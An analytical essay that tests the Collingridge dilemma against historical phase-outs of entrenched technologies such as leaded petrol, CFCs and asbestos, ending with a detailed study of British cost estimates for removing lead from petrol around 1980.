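# Phasing Out Entrenched Technologies as a Test of the Collingridge Dilemma

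## What Collingridge claimed about late control

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is expensive and takes years. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Birmingham, set out this argument in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. It is now often cited in technology assessment, the field that studies the likely effects of technologies so that governments can act on them.

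Part of Collingridge's argument concerns what happens when governments act late. Six technologies provide evidence on this: leaded petrol, CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans), asbestos, the insecticide DDT, coal power, and cars as they were built before safety rules. Governments restricted, removed or altered all six after they were widely used.

### The two halves of the dilemma

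Collingridge started from the premise that people can avoid a technology's unwanted effects only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and can change it to prevent them (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes Collingridge (p. 19) as writing that in a technology's early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, "but by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

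Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed its design or use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in the fuel or the effects on social life. Seventy years later the effects were plain, but the car was very hard to change. He called the first situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the second the "control horn".

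Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Collingridge held that nobody can fully justify a decision in advance, and he doubted that forecasting would become good enough to guide a new technology. So he focused on control and asked how to keep technologies "corrigible", meaning that people can find a mistake quickly and correct it cheaply. He advised proceeding in small steps, watching for bad effects and keeping other options open. He did not regard control as hopeless, though readers who know only the quotation could easily think he did.

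Either horn of the dilemma can also fail without the other. A government may have good warning of a harm and do nothing for decades, in which case ignorance was not the obstacle. Or it may learn of a harm very late and still remove the cause within a few years at modest cost. Croy objects that most technologies fall between the horns, because knowledge of their effects comes gradually. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late". The control horn needs only a rough definition: control is late if it comes after the technology is in wide use.

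### How a technology becomes entrenched

Collingridge explained the control horn by entrenchment. Other technologies, firms and habits adjust to a technology, and changing it then means changing them too.

The car shows how this happens. At first it runs on roads built for horses. Then other technologies adapt to it. Engineers surface the roads for its weight and speed, oil companies develop a fuel for its engine, and engine designers come to rely on that fuel. Firms invest in assembly plants, filling stations and repair shops, most of which would lose their value without cars. Households take homes and jobs that they can reach only by driving. Each adjustment is sensible on its own and makes the next one more likely. After some decades, changing one part means changing several. A new fuel may not suit existing engines, and a new engine may need a fuel that no filling station sells. Collingridge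 knew of such a case because he supervised the thesis of McEvoy (1979), *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, which treats oil refineries and car engines as a single system.

Entrenchment is social and economic as well as technical. In *Glossary*, Russell and Williams (2002) define it to include supporting institutions, infrastructure, economic advantage and "shared evaluations", meaning agreement on what the technology is worth. They add that these strengthen one another. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. The comparison goes further than the argument warrants, because dependencies such as supply contracts are easier to change than rails. A web of dependencies makes a technology harder to change, but how much harder varies from one technology to the next.

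Collingridge expected some technologies to be harder to give up than others. Genus and Stirling report that he named long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology. He applied these criteria to high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. By the same criteria, coal-fired power stations should be hard to give up and aerosol propellants fairly easy. He also expected two obstacles that have little to do with engineering: competition could narrow the options that firms consider, and experts with a stake in a technology would shield it from criticism.

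Two of Collingridge's measures make "costly and slow" more precise. Control cost is the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that proves mistaken. It includes new equipment, more expensive materials and plants that close early, but not the damage the mistake did in the meantime. Response time is the time from the decision to control a technology until the control takes full effect. If a government bans a product and the last units leave service twenty years later, the response time is twenty years. The years the government spent arguing before it decided are a separate delay with different causes. A historian who counts the two delays as one will blame the technology for a political failure, or the other way round.

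Economists have a related idea, lock-in, which they owe largely to Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose that a buyer who prefers A would get a benefit of 10 from A and 6 from B if nobody else used either, and that every earlier user of a technology adds 1 to its benefit. With n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> earlier users, this buyer chooses A as long as

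10 + n<sub>A</sub> > 6 + n<sub>B</sub>,

and therefore switches to B once B is more than four users ahead. Buyers who prefer B switch to A in the same way. Until one technology has such a lead, everybody picks a favourite and the gap moves up or down by one at random. Sooner or later it crosses one of the two limits, and from then on every newcomer chooses the same technology, whatever he or she would have preferred.

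Arthur concluded that an economy can lock itself into a technology that is not the best one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily get it out. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which outlived the mechanical typewriters it was made for. But lock-in is not quite the same as the control horn of Collingridge's dilemma. In Arthur's model, buyers choose freely and only once, whereas a ban removes one of the options, so the important question is how well new buyers can manage with the other. The model also leaves out the cost of replacing what earlier buyers already own, which in some phase-outs is most of the total cost.

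### A weak version and a strong version

"Costly and slow" doesn't specify how costly, how slow, or compared with what, so it can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that late control costs more and takes longer than early control would have. The strong reading is that late control costs so much that it usually fails or nobody tries it.

Collingridge's own words support both the weak and the strong version. Schippl (2024), in *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles*, quotes a passage from page 17 that is close to the weak version. In it, Collingridge wrote of a well-established technology, "Control may still be possible but has become very difficult, expensive and slow." The full sentence on page 19, which Croy prints and Genus and Stirling shorten, leans towards the strong version because it describes the control of technology as difficult "and not rarely impossible".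 However, Collingridge applied that phrase to the dilemma as a whole and did not say how often "not rarely" is.

Later writers have tended to shift between the two versions. Croy recasts the dilemma as a formal argument that starts from the premise that late change is "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming" and concludes that late control is not feasible. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) first presents the dilemma as the view that we cannot control well-developed technologies, and in the next sentence describes their course as extremely difficult and costly to reverse. The shift is understandable, because no government will adopt a control that is too expensive. But the strong version requires that costs usually reach that point, and the idea of entrenchment cannot establish whether they do.

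A successful late phase-out counts against the strong version. (A phase-out is a planned reduction of a technology or substance to zero, or to a few permitted uses, over a set period.) One success is enough to refute the claim that late control is impossible. Parson takes roughly this position in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, and thinks that experience disproves only the most extreme statement of the dilemma. Refuting the claim that late control *usually* fails would require many successes, and some idea of how many technologies with well-known harms people never tried to control, or tried to control and gave up on. Slow successes are hard to classify. A control that takes full effect forty years after the decision has worked, but Collingridge could fairly cite it as an example of what he meant.

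The same phase-out provides almost no evidence about the weak version, which compares the cost of late control with that of early control. Suppose a late ban cost £1 billion. The weak version holds for that case if an early ban would have cost £100 million, but fails if it would have cost £2 billion. Testing the weak version therefore requires an estimate of what an early ban would have cost, even though it never happened.

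Acting early would probably often have been cheaper because there was less to change, but there are reasons to doubt that it always would have been. The only replacement available early on may be poor or expensive, and chemists or engineers may later find a better one for reasons unconnected with the control. Early control also falls on technologies that would have turned out harmless, and a fair estimate has to include what people lose when those are restricted.

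Croy also objects that keeping a technology corrigible costs money, for monitoring and for alternatives that may never be used, and that nobody can say early on how much of this is worth buying. Collingridge admitted the expense. In a passage Croy quotes from page 38, he called it a "control cost", although according to Genus and Stirling he had used that term five pages earlier for the cost of the remedy. The two costs need to be kept separate because the weak version compares paying in advance to keep a technology easy to change with paying later to change one that has become hard to change. Which is larger depends on how often mistakes occur and how bad they are, and Croy complains that Collingridge left no way of estimating either.

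### What to look for in the six cases

How hard a technology is to phase out may depend largely on whether the control must cover installed stock, meaning what is already in place, or only new production. A ban on making asbestos board, for example, does not remove the board already in people's walls. A control on new production will clear stock that wears out quickly in a few years, at no extra cost. But when the stock lasts for generations, somebody must pay to remove it or live with it.

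The next thing to look for is a substitute, a product or method that does the same job well enough to replace the one being removed. For example, hydrocarbon gases replaced CFCs in spray cans. Where no acceptable substitute seems to exist, governments often exempt particular uses, such as spraying DDT indoors against mosquitoes that carry malaria.

The forecast cost of a control is what people expect it to cost before a government adopts it, and the realised cost is what they later find it cost. A carmaker might tell a ministry that a new part will add £200 to every car and discover three years later that it adds £80. The strong version depends on forecasts, because a government that decides not to try has only the forecast to go on.

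Measuring how long each delay lasted involves some judgement. Leaded petrol is the best-documented case. General Motors researchers first tried lead as a fuel additive in 1921, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, record that many experts warned of the danger to health in 1925, when American companies were only beginning to sell the fuel widely. The phase-out began nearly half a century later, in the 1970s, so a complete lack of warning does not explain the delay.

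For the other technologies, "first serious warning" means the first substantial one from scientists, doctors or officials. The public often heard much later. DDT became a political issue with Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in 1962, and car design with Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. The warning and control dates for coal power concern carbon dioxide, since complaints about coal smoke are centuries older than power stations. "First major control" includes measures short of a ban, such as the British asbestos rules of 1931, which dealt with dust in factories, and the American car law of 1966, which led to safety standards for new vehicles.

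| Technology | First wide use | First serious warning | First major control | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1920s | 1925 | 1970s | No road-fuel sales since 2021 |
| CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | 1978 (US) | Production for most uses ended by 2010 |
| Asbestos | 1880s | 1898 | 1931 (UK) | EU ban since 2005; still in use elsewhere |
| DDT | 1940s | 1946 | 1972 (US) | Treaty limits since 2004; disease control exempt |
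| Coal power | Early 1900s | 1965 | 2005 (EU) | Ended in the UK in 2024; still in use elsewhere |
| Unsafe car | 1910s | 1930s | 1966 (US) | Cars still in use, under safety rules |

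## Three readings of the historical record

In five of the six cases, at least 25 years passed between the first serious warning and the first major control. For CFCs, the gap was four years. Governments eventually controlled all six technologies, at least in some countries. On a pessimistic reading, the long delays confirm the control horn. On an optimistic reading, the eventual controls refute the strong version. On a conditional reading, a technology's age matters less than whether a substitute exists, how many firms make the product, how much of it is already installed and who stands to lose.

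### The pessimistic reading

Much of the evidence for the pessimistic reading comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes of case studies from 2001 and 2013. For the first volume, the editors asked each author when scientists had first given a credible warning and what regulators then did. According to the agency's summary chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, effective action in many cases came years or decades after the warning, and in some more than a century after. For example, researchers showed in 1897 that benzene, a solvent also present in petrol, is a powerful poison to bone marrow, but regulators made little progress in limiting the damage until the 1960s and 1970s.

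Ignorance explains only part of such delays. Often somebody had adequate information, but it did not reach decision-makers, or they discounted it for short-term economic or political reasons. In 1988 a British expert committee on BSE, or mad cow disease, thought the science might justify banning all cattle brains from human food, but did not press for a ban because it seemed politically unrealistic. The strong version predicts such outcomes, in which nobody tries a control because the resistance looks too great.

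The agency's explanation partly restates entrenchment, with more emphasis on prices. The makers of asbestos, CFCs and PCBs (oily chemicals once common in electrical equipment) did not pay for the damage their products did, so the products were cheap and better substitutes stayed off the market for longer. The 2013 volume adds that owners of very expensive plant tend to recover their investment before they seriously address the plant's risks. It also blames what it calls technological monopolies. When lead dominated the market for petrol additives, for example, few firms had reason to develop alternatives.

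*Time to Break the "Lock-In" Impediments to Chemicals Management* (2022) extends the argument to hazardous chemicals in general. It borrows the idea of lock-in from research on fossil fuels, where economic, social, technical and political forces reinforce one another, and applies it to asbestos, the weedkiller paraquat and PFOS, a chemical once common in stain repellents. Its main criticism is that regulators consider too little of the system, often addressing demand for a chemical but not its supply. A country might ban a weedkiller on its own farms and still let its factories make it for export.

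Recent figures on chemicals give the pessimist some support. *From Ambition to Action* (2025) notes that the volume of known hazardous substances used in the EU rose over the past decade, even though the EU has some of the world's most developed chemical rules. Manufacturers also defend their markets. According to *Complementing global chemicals management through shaping consumer behavior* (2025), the largest current and former makers of PFAS, the group of persistent "forever chemicals" that includes PFOS, spent about $55.7 million on lobbying about PFAS and other chemical rules between 2019 and 2022.

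The case studies give clearer evidence that control was slow than that it was costly. They measure the time from warning to action, which is mostly the delay before a decision rather than Collingridge's response time. The editors also asked about costs and benefits, but the authors found this the hardest question to answer, and the agency did not attempt a general analysis. Entrenchment also does not explain every delay. The British agriculture ministry first told the health department about BSE some 17 months after learning of it, and officials can withhold information from each other in this way about a new technology as easily as about an old one.

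The agency is less fatalistic than its evidence might suggest. It wants governments to act earlier and on weaker proof, and it argues that restrictions on asbestos, CFCs and PCBs stimulated innovation elsewhere. It also thinks early action would rarely restrict harmless technologies, because a review of 88 alleged false alarms confirmed only four. If early warnings are usually right, the weak version becomes more plausible, since early control would waste little. But the review covered only cases that somebody had already called false alarms. It shows that critics make this accusation too freely, but it doesn't measure how often early warnings in general are wrong.

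### The optimistic reading

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues for the optimistic reading in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Collingridge relied mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s. Parson argues that the United States and other industrial democracies have since cut old forms of pollution and limited new risks with remarkable success. Because of that record, he rejects the extreme form of the dilemma, though he accepts that the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread.

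Parson's explanation is that control becomes easier to achieve over time. In his summary, we start to clean up dirty cars only after putting millions of them on the road. Advocates of control often lose the early disputes, when opponents say that the activity is too small to matter, too valuable to restrict or impossible to replace. As the number of cars or factories grows, it becomes harder to call the harm trivial. Meanwhile, the dispute over feasibility makes clear which technical problems need solving. Engineers solve some of them, and it becomes harder to call the remedy impossible or ruinous.

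Parson and Collingridge therefore disagree about the effects of a technology's growth. Collingridge stressed that wider use makes more firms and households dependent on the technology. Parson recognises this, but adds that wider use also makes the harm more obvious, and that debate over the harm leads to better remedies. These effects can occur together, so the optimistic reading is right about a technology if the pressure for control and the quality of the remedies grow faster than people's dependence on it.

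The technology's damage must also be the kind that can be dealt with later. Parson admits that letting harm build up and then controlling it counts as success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", with no sudden collapse or irreversible loss in the meantime. A river may recover after a factory stops polluting it, but an extinct species will not return. Control cost excludes the damage done before a control takes effect, so a government could impose one cheaply and quickly and still have acted too late.

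Parson expects some risks to be more manageable than others. He describes three types that societies have controlled fairly well and three that they have found harder to control, and he warns that the types overlap.

| Type of risk | Parson's examples | Why control is easier or harder |
|---|---|---|
| *Easier:* familiar harm, even from a new technology | Air pollutants from combustion | Regulators know how the harm arises and have tools to deal with it |
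| *Easier:* rare disasters in systems with built-in precautions | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Competent operators run a few sites or standard designs, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety |
| *Easier:* extreme risks from scientific research | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders | Public funders can set conditions or pause the work |
| *Harder:* newly discovered kinds of harm | Smog, acid rain, ozone depletion | Scientists disagree at first, and the products are already in wide use |
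| *Harder:* harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, climate engineering | Officials have to control behaviour, which is harder to monitor and raises questions of liberty |
| *Harder:* loosely defined technologies | Nanotechnology, synthetic biology, artificial intelligence | Rules cover too much or too little and are easy to evade |

Not all of the successes Parson cites are evidence about late control. The pause on some genetic experiments in the 1970s was early control, because scientists acted before anyone had built an industry on them. Nuclear power is more complicated. Collingridge thought it illustrated his dilemma better than any other technology. Parson replies that its safety record is very good, and that the projected number of deaths from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the worst at an American commercial reactor, is zero. But Collingridge also objected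 that nuclear power was inflexible, and a technology can be inflexible even if it causes few deaths. The best support for the optimistic reading comes from ordinary pollution, where control came after the technology had spread.

Responses to a newly discovered kind of harm are slow for several reasons. Scientists need time to test the claim, and some will sincerely doubt it. Firms whose products are threatened join the dispute and may present their commercial interest as scientific doubt. Even after the science has settled, the government may lack the legal powers, expertise or public support to act. Parson finds this pattern in nearly all the most contentious environmental issues of the past half century, including the build-up of fat-soluble chemicals in wildlife that Rachel Carson publicised and the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer. He makes a partial exception for climate change. Scientists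 have known its basic mechanism for more than a century, and he attributes most of the later controversy to interests opposed to controls.

From this he concludes that the novelty of a harm predicts delay better than the novelty of the technology. The six cases don't fit this conclusion neatly. CFCs had the shortest delay even though ozone depletion was a newly discovered harm, and leaded petrol had the longest even though people had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. The comparison is rough because the American CFC rule of 1978 was only a first step, and because scientists recognised the harm from low doses of lead much later than lead poisoning itself. Still, something other than the novelty of the harm must have affected the delays.

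### The conditional reading

Several lines of research suggest what that might be. One is the study of technological decline, which is fairly new because historians and economists have paid far more attention to how technologies arise than to how they end. Koretsky and Stegmaier, in *Technologies in Decline* (2023), a book they edited with two colleagues, argue that decline is not innovation in reverse. They treat a technology as a network of devices, infrastructure, laws, skills and habits, much as Collingridge did. It declines as the ties in this network break, and some ties are easier to break than others. A government can therefore remove one substance and leave the rest of the system in place, as happened when CFCs were phased out and refrigerators stayed in use.

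Koretsky defines decline as a fall in production or use to a niche or to nothing, so a technology can decline without disappearing. The editors warn that decline can reverse, as when countries reopen coal mines in an energy crisis. On this view, the important question is which ties hold a technology in place and how hard they are to replace.

*Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)* (2024) distinguishes three ways of replacing a hazardous chemical. A food company could replace a preservative with a different one, or it could make preservatives unnecessary by redesigning the packaging or delivering the food faster. Redesigning a product or a whole system is often more complex and may need more investment, so companies have often preferred to swap one chemical for another. This keeps the cost of control down, but the new chemical is sometimes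 similar enough to be hazardous too.

A substitute may also prolong the use of what it was meant to replace. Frédéric Goulet's chapter in *Technologies in Decline*, on biological alternatives to synthetic pesticides, explores how developing alternatives can contribute to both the decline of a problematic technology and its continuity. One can imagine farmers using the new product alongside the old one, or a government putting off a ban until the alternative is as good in every respect.

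The effect of the number of producers is harder to predict. A regulator can more easily inspect and negotiate with five firms than five thousand, and Parson gives the small number of sites as one reason nuclear safety is manageable. But five firms can also organise against a regulator more easily, as the PFAS lobbying suggests.

Installed stock can matter more than either. Suppose factories make a million units of a product each year and a substitute costs £10 more per unit. Banning new production then costs £10 million a year, whether the product is five years old or fifty. But if 40 million units are already in people's homes and each costs £100 to remove, removing them all costs £4 billion. Industrial plant creates a similar problem. Industry representatives interviewed for *Value Conflicts in Designing for Safety* (2021) said companies often invest in infrastructure for 20 to 40 years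 and add safety measures to what they already have.

Medicines can become expensive to change before they go on sale, so a technology's age can be a poor guide to how entrenched it is. *Breaking Lock-ins to Enable a Green Pharmacy* (Shalin, Diamond and Wang, 2026) examines why companies rarely design drugs to do less harm once they reach rivers and soil. Chemists can alter a molecule cheaply only in the first stages of research. Large companies typically acquire a drug after the second of three phases of clinical trials, and by then a substantial change to the molecule would mean new trials, new approval and years of delay while the patent runs down.

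Finally, resistance depends on who bears the cost. Koretsky and Stegmaier point out that the losers include both powerful firms and vulnerable communities that depend on the technology for a living. The same total cost may meet little resistance if millions of customers each pay a few pounds, but fierce resistance if a town loses its only large employer.

Age still matters on the conditional reading because it affects most of these conditions. As a technology ages, its installed stock usually grows and more people come to depend on it, which makes control more expensive, but substitutes often improve, which makes control cheaper. A more serious weakness is that the reading includes several conditions but no measure of how much each one matters. Anyone can then explain a cheap phase-out afterwards by its good substitutes and an expensive one by its large stock. To be more than hindsight, the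 reading has to identify conditions that people could have observed before the control began.

### Where the readings disagree

For leaded petrol, the first question is whether an observer in 1980 had good reason to think the technology too entrenched to remove. The second is whether the phase-out was as costly and slow as that judgment implied. A pessimist expects a costly, slow phase-out, whereas an optimist expects the remedies to have become cheaper along the way. With CFCs, the disagreement is over why control worked. If it worked because there were few producers and ready substitutes, it is weak evidence about technologies without those conditions.

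The dispute over asbestos is about how much a ban achieves when most of the material is already in buildings. The dispute over DDT is about whether a control that still allows some uses has succeeded. For coal power, the question is whether governments can compensate the people who lose from a phase-out, and how much that would cost. Car safety raises the possibility that a government can make an entrenched technology much less harmful without removing it.

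Two further disagreements concern method. One is how to measure the losses from acting late, taking into account the harm done during the delay and the unknown losses that acting early would have caused. The other is whether we can estimate how often late control fails from six technologies that governments did eventually control.

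## Lead in petrol as it looked in 1980

Collingridge used leaded petrol as his case study of entrenchment, first in a 1979 article and then in chapter 3 of his book. McEvoy's 1979 thesis, which Collingridge supervised, put the cost to Britain of removing the lead at about $14 billion. A government working party's estimate, published the same year, was much lower, mainly because it allowed the quality of petrol to fall.

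### Why refiners added lead

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark lights it. The flame should then spread smoothly through the cylinder, but sometimes the part of the mixture farthest from the spark gets so hot that it explodes before the flame arrives. Engineers call this knock. The driver hears it as a metallic ringing at low speed, but at high speed the noise of the car hides it, and knock can make a hole in a piston before the driver notices anything.

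Knock limits how much an engine can compress its fuel, and so how efficient it can be. By McEvoy's figures, an engine with a compression ratio of 9.5 is about 10% more efficient than one with a ratio of 7, but it needs fuel that scores about 10 points higher on the octane scale, which measures resistance to knock. Chemists set the scale with two pure liquids: iso-octane, which resists knock and scores 100, and n-heptane, which knocks easily and scores 0. Petrol with an octane number of 92 resists knock as well as a mixture of 92% iso-octane and 8% n-heptane.

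A refiner can raise petrol's octane number by increasing its share of branched and ring-shaped molecules, which resist knock better than straight chains, or by using an additive. Thomas Midgley, who worked on fuels at General Motors, began testing additives in 1916. He started with iodine, on the mistaken theory that a coloured fuel would absorb light energy and so resist knock. He later worked through the periodic table and found 143 substances that helped. The most cost-effective was tetraethyl lead, in which four ethyl groups surround a lead atom and allow it to dissolve in petrol. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that a penny's worth was enough for a gallon.

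When leaded fuel burns, it leaves lead oxides that would soon foul the engine. Manufacturers therefore added compounds of bromine and chlorine, which turn the oxides into salts that evaporate and leave through the exhaust. About three-quarters of the lead in petrol reached the air this way.

### The chance to stop in 1925

Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. That year Midgley calculated that it could win 20% of the American market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died within a week from making the additive, after suffering delusions and violent spasms. Others had died over the previous year at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and the state of New Jersey banned the fuel. Its makers had suspended sales by 20 May 1925, when the US Public Health Service held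 a conference on it.

The dead men had breathed concentrated vapour, and the companies argued that the diluted product was safe for motorists. Critics worried about slow poisoning from exhaust. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the poisoning would come on very gradually. Needleman and Gee record that he expected nearly everyone to be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the danger.

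The companies' main defence was that leaded petrol had no practical substitute. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, told the conference that other fuels could prevent knock but that the industry could not supply them in the volume required. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard specialist in industrial disease, urged the companies to find another additive. Kovarik shows from company papers that General Motors and Standard Oil knew of several alternatives. Petrol containing 10% to 20% ethanol resisted knock as well as leaded petrol, and about two dozen industrial countries already used such blends. Standard Oil itself sold a blend with benzol (crude benzene), which one of its executives privately rated as equal or superior to the leaded fuel. Refiners were also learning to make petrol that had a higher octane number before any additive was mixed in.

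The conference led to a committee of six medical experts, which reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. Its estimate of public exposure relied on a test by Ethyl, the company that General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. In that test, 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine, which is nearly the reverse of McEvoy's later figure. The committee did warn that the danger might grow if the fuel became common, and asked for the research to continue. One member also wanted an intensive search for less poisonous additives. For the next forty years, most of the research came from one laboratory, whose director was also Ethyl's medical director.

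A ban in 1925 would have disturbed very little. Leaded petrol was two years old, ordinary petrol was still on sale, and carmakers did not yet rely on lead. Midgley's forecast of a $36 million profit at 3 cents a gallon implies sales of 1.2 billion gallons. The Ford Motor Company had told a committee member that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. The alcohol in a gallon of blended fuel would then have cost between 1 and 4 cents, against 1 cent for lead. On these rough figures, replacing the lead in all 1.2 billion gallons would have cost at most an extra $36 million a year, and less after subtracting the cost of the petrol that the alcohol displaced.

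The true cost might have been higher. Alcohol holds less energy than petrol, and distillers would have needed to supply 120 to 240 million gallons a year, which could have pushed up the price. Benzol would have been a poor choice because benzene is itself a poison. Still, nobody would have had to rebuild a refinery or replace a car. In that respect the episode supports the weak version of Collingridge's claim.

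### How engines and refineries grew together

Once refiners could raise octane cheaply, carmakers designed engines with higher compression, which needed fuel of still higher octane. McEvoy describes this as a feedback loop. By the 1970s most European cars needed petrol of about 99 octane. Ordinary refining produced 93 to 95, and refiners added lead to make up the difference.

Britain's reliance on high-octane petrol was still growing while governments debated lead. Sales figures in McEvoy's thesis show that the two highest grades, four-star and five-star, rose from 66% of British petrol in 1972 to 81% in 1978.

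Refiners could have made four-star petrol without lead, but only by working their reformers harder. Reformers are the units that rearrange the molecules in the lighter parts of crude oil to raise their octane number. Running them harder yields less petrol and uses more energy, so the refiner has to buy more crude oil and often more equipment. Lead also protected engines on the road somewhat better than laboratory tests indicated, so McEvoy thought that unleaded four-star would need an octane number of about 102 to match leaded petrol of 99.

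British refiners also could not simply copy American ones, which already made unleaded petrol. American refineries turned about half of each barrel of crude into petrol, while British ones turned a quarter or less into petrol. McEvoy warned that if European refiners adopted American methods, they would make far more petrol than Europe could use unless some refineries closed.

Many engines had also come to depend on lead as a lubricant. It left a soft coating on the valve seats, the surfaces the valves close against. Without this coating, the valves could wear into seats made of plain cast iron. *Lead in the Environment* (1983), a report by the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the British government, found that carmakers could harden the seats of new engines at negligible cost. The difficulty was cars already on the road, although most of these would have needed only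 about a tenth of the lead then allowed.

### McEvoy's estimates

McEvoy compared several ways of reducing the lead that British cars emitted. Besides changing the fuel, he considered traps, which are boxes of steel wool or metal mesh fitted in place of the silencer to catch lead particles in the exhaust. He expressed the benefit of each option as the fall in the blood lead of a "standard man", an adult who breathes city air, eats an average diet and starts with 17 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood. McEvoy regretted using an adult man, because the main worry was about children, but he had too little data to model anyone else.

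| Option | Total cost (billions of 1976 dollars) | Fall in blood lead (micrograms per 100 ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut lead from 0.45 to 0.40 grams per litre | 0.2–0.5 | 0.7 |
| Fit exhaust traps | 0.3–0.5 | 2.9–4.6 |
| Cut lead to 0.15 grams per litre | 1.9–3.5 | 3.9 |
| Cut lead to 0.15 grams per litre and fit traps | 2.2–4.1 | 5.0–5.5 |
| Remove all lead | 14 | 5.9 |

He concluded that a government was unlikely to choose total removal, because a cut to 0.15 grams combined with traps would achieve nearly as much for about a third of the cost or less. He favoured traps, alone or with a cut in lead, because they were cheap and a government could abandon them without much loss if later research found lead harmless or if oil ran short. Money spent on refineries could not be recovered. This reasoning follows Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct, which in this case was an argument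 against removing the lead.

The estimate for total removal combines a single investment in refineries with two costs that recur every year:

$1,209m + ($445m + $866m) ÷ 0.10 = $14,319m

The $445 million is for running the extra refinery equipment and the $866 million is for extra crude oil. Dividing a yearly cost by 0.10 gives the equivalent lump sum today, because $10 in the bank at 10% interest pays $1 a year for ever. More than 90% of the $14 billion comes from the yearly costs, and the oil alone accounts for 60%.

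The figure for oil looks much too high. McEvoy assumed that unleaded petrol would require 8% more crude, the top of a range of 3% to 8% published by the European refiners' association. He applied this to all the crude oil Britain used in 1976, which gave 7.8 million tonnes. But only about a sixth of that oil became petrol, and a graph elsewhere in the thesis shows the extra crude as a percentage of petrol. On that basis, 8% comes to about 1.4 million tonnes, and the total falls to roughly $7 billion. The range of 3% to 8% also covered the cut to 0.15 grams, yet he put all the yearly costs of that cut at $237 million or less, which also suggests that his figure for oil is too high.

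McEvoy acknowledged that much of the other data came from companies with a stake in the answer, and he called the data on total removal "undeniably suspect". The $445 million comes from a 1971 article by A. S. Hawkes of Ethyl's European company, although British government figures roughly agreed with Hawkes on the investment. For the traps, McEvoy rejected a government laboratory's figures, which implied a cost of $0.8 to $2 billion, because they described an early design. He instead used figures from Ethyl and from Associated Octel, the British maker of lead additives, both of which would keep their market if cars had traps. The Royal Commission later argued against traps as a long-term measure because they released bursts of lead when a car sped up after driving in town, and because it doubted that scrap dealers would dispose of them safely.

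The most important assumption was that petrol had to keep its octane number. Refineries could make two-star petrol, at about 92 octane, without lead and with little change to their equipment, so carmakers could have designed new engines to run on it. McEvoy estimated that this would take thirteen years, with five until the first suitable cars went on sale and another seven or eight for them to replace the old ones. He did not estimate the cost, because carmakers kept their design costs secret and he expected those costs to be very large. But he accepted that, if design costs were counted separately, lead-free petrol would tend to be the best option.

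### What British officials expected

British policy in the 1970s was to stop lead pollution from growing. In 1972 the government announced a series of cuts in the permitted lead content, then 0.84 grams per litre, to hold emissions at their 1971 level. According to the Royal Commission, petrol consumption rose by 28% between 1971 and 1980, and lead emissions by 3%. In 1976 ministers set a target of 0.40 grams per litre by 1981. The trade magazine Commercial Motor, in *Government pulls the lead out*, reported that the minister gave the balance of payments as the reason for not cutting lead faster, since less lead meant importing more oil.

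Officials also doubted that lead in the air mattered much. In June 1978 a minister said that lead enters the body mainly through food and drink, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. A month later an MP asked what it would cost to remove lead from petrol altogether. The government replied that nobody had estimated the cost but that it would be "substantial". It took a high cost for granted before anyone had worked it out, an attitude that the strong version of Collingridge's claim describes well.

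In July 1979, according to Hansard, a working party of civil servants and representatives of the oil and motor industries put the cost at about £75 million a year for traps and £200 million a year for lead-free petrol. The higher figure was about £18 a year for each motorist. As a minister explained in Hansard in 1981, hardly any of this would appear in the price at the pump. Motorists would pay for the extra petrol needed to cover the same distance and for the redesign of engines.

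The Royal Commission gives the working party's totals for the twenty years to 1998 as £414 million for traps, £844 million for a cut to 0.15 grams and £826 million for lead-free petrol. At two dollars to the pound, the cut to 0.15 grams costs $1.7 billion, close to the bottom of McEvoy's range. Lead-free petrol costs about the same, an eighth of McEvoy's figure. The shorter period explains little of the gap, since McEvoy's total over twenty years would still be about $12 billion. The working party assumed that new cars would run on unleaded petrol of 92 octane while existing cars kept using leaded petrol. It therefore allowed for only 1.15 million tonnes of extra crude a year, and the costs built up gradually as new cars replaced old ones.

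The oil companies also preferred this approach. According to Hansard, when the government was choosing its next step, they told it that they would rather introduce lead-free petrol at a lower octane and keep the current fuels for existing cars. They preferred this because it saved them from rebuilding refineries and left carmakers to adapt. McEvoy's $14 billion was therefore based on a requirement that the refiners did not want.

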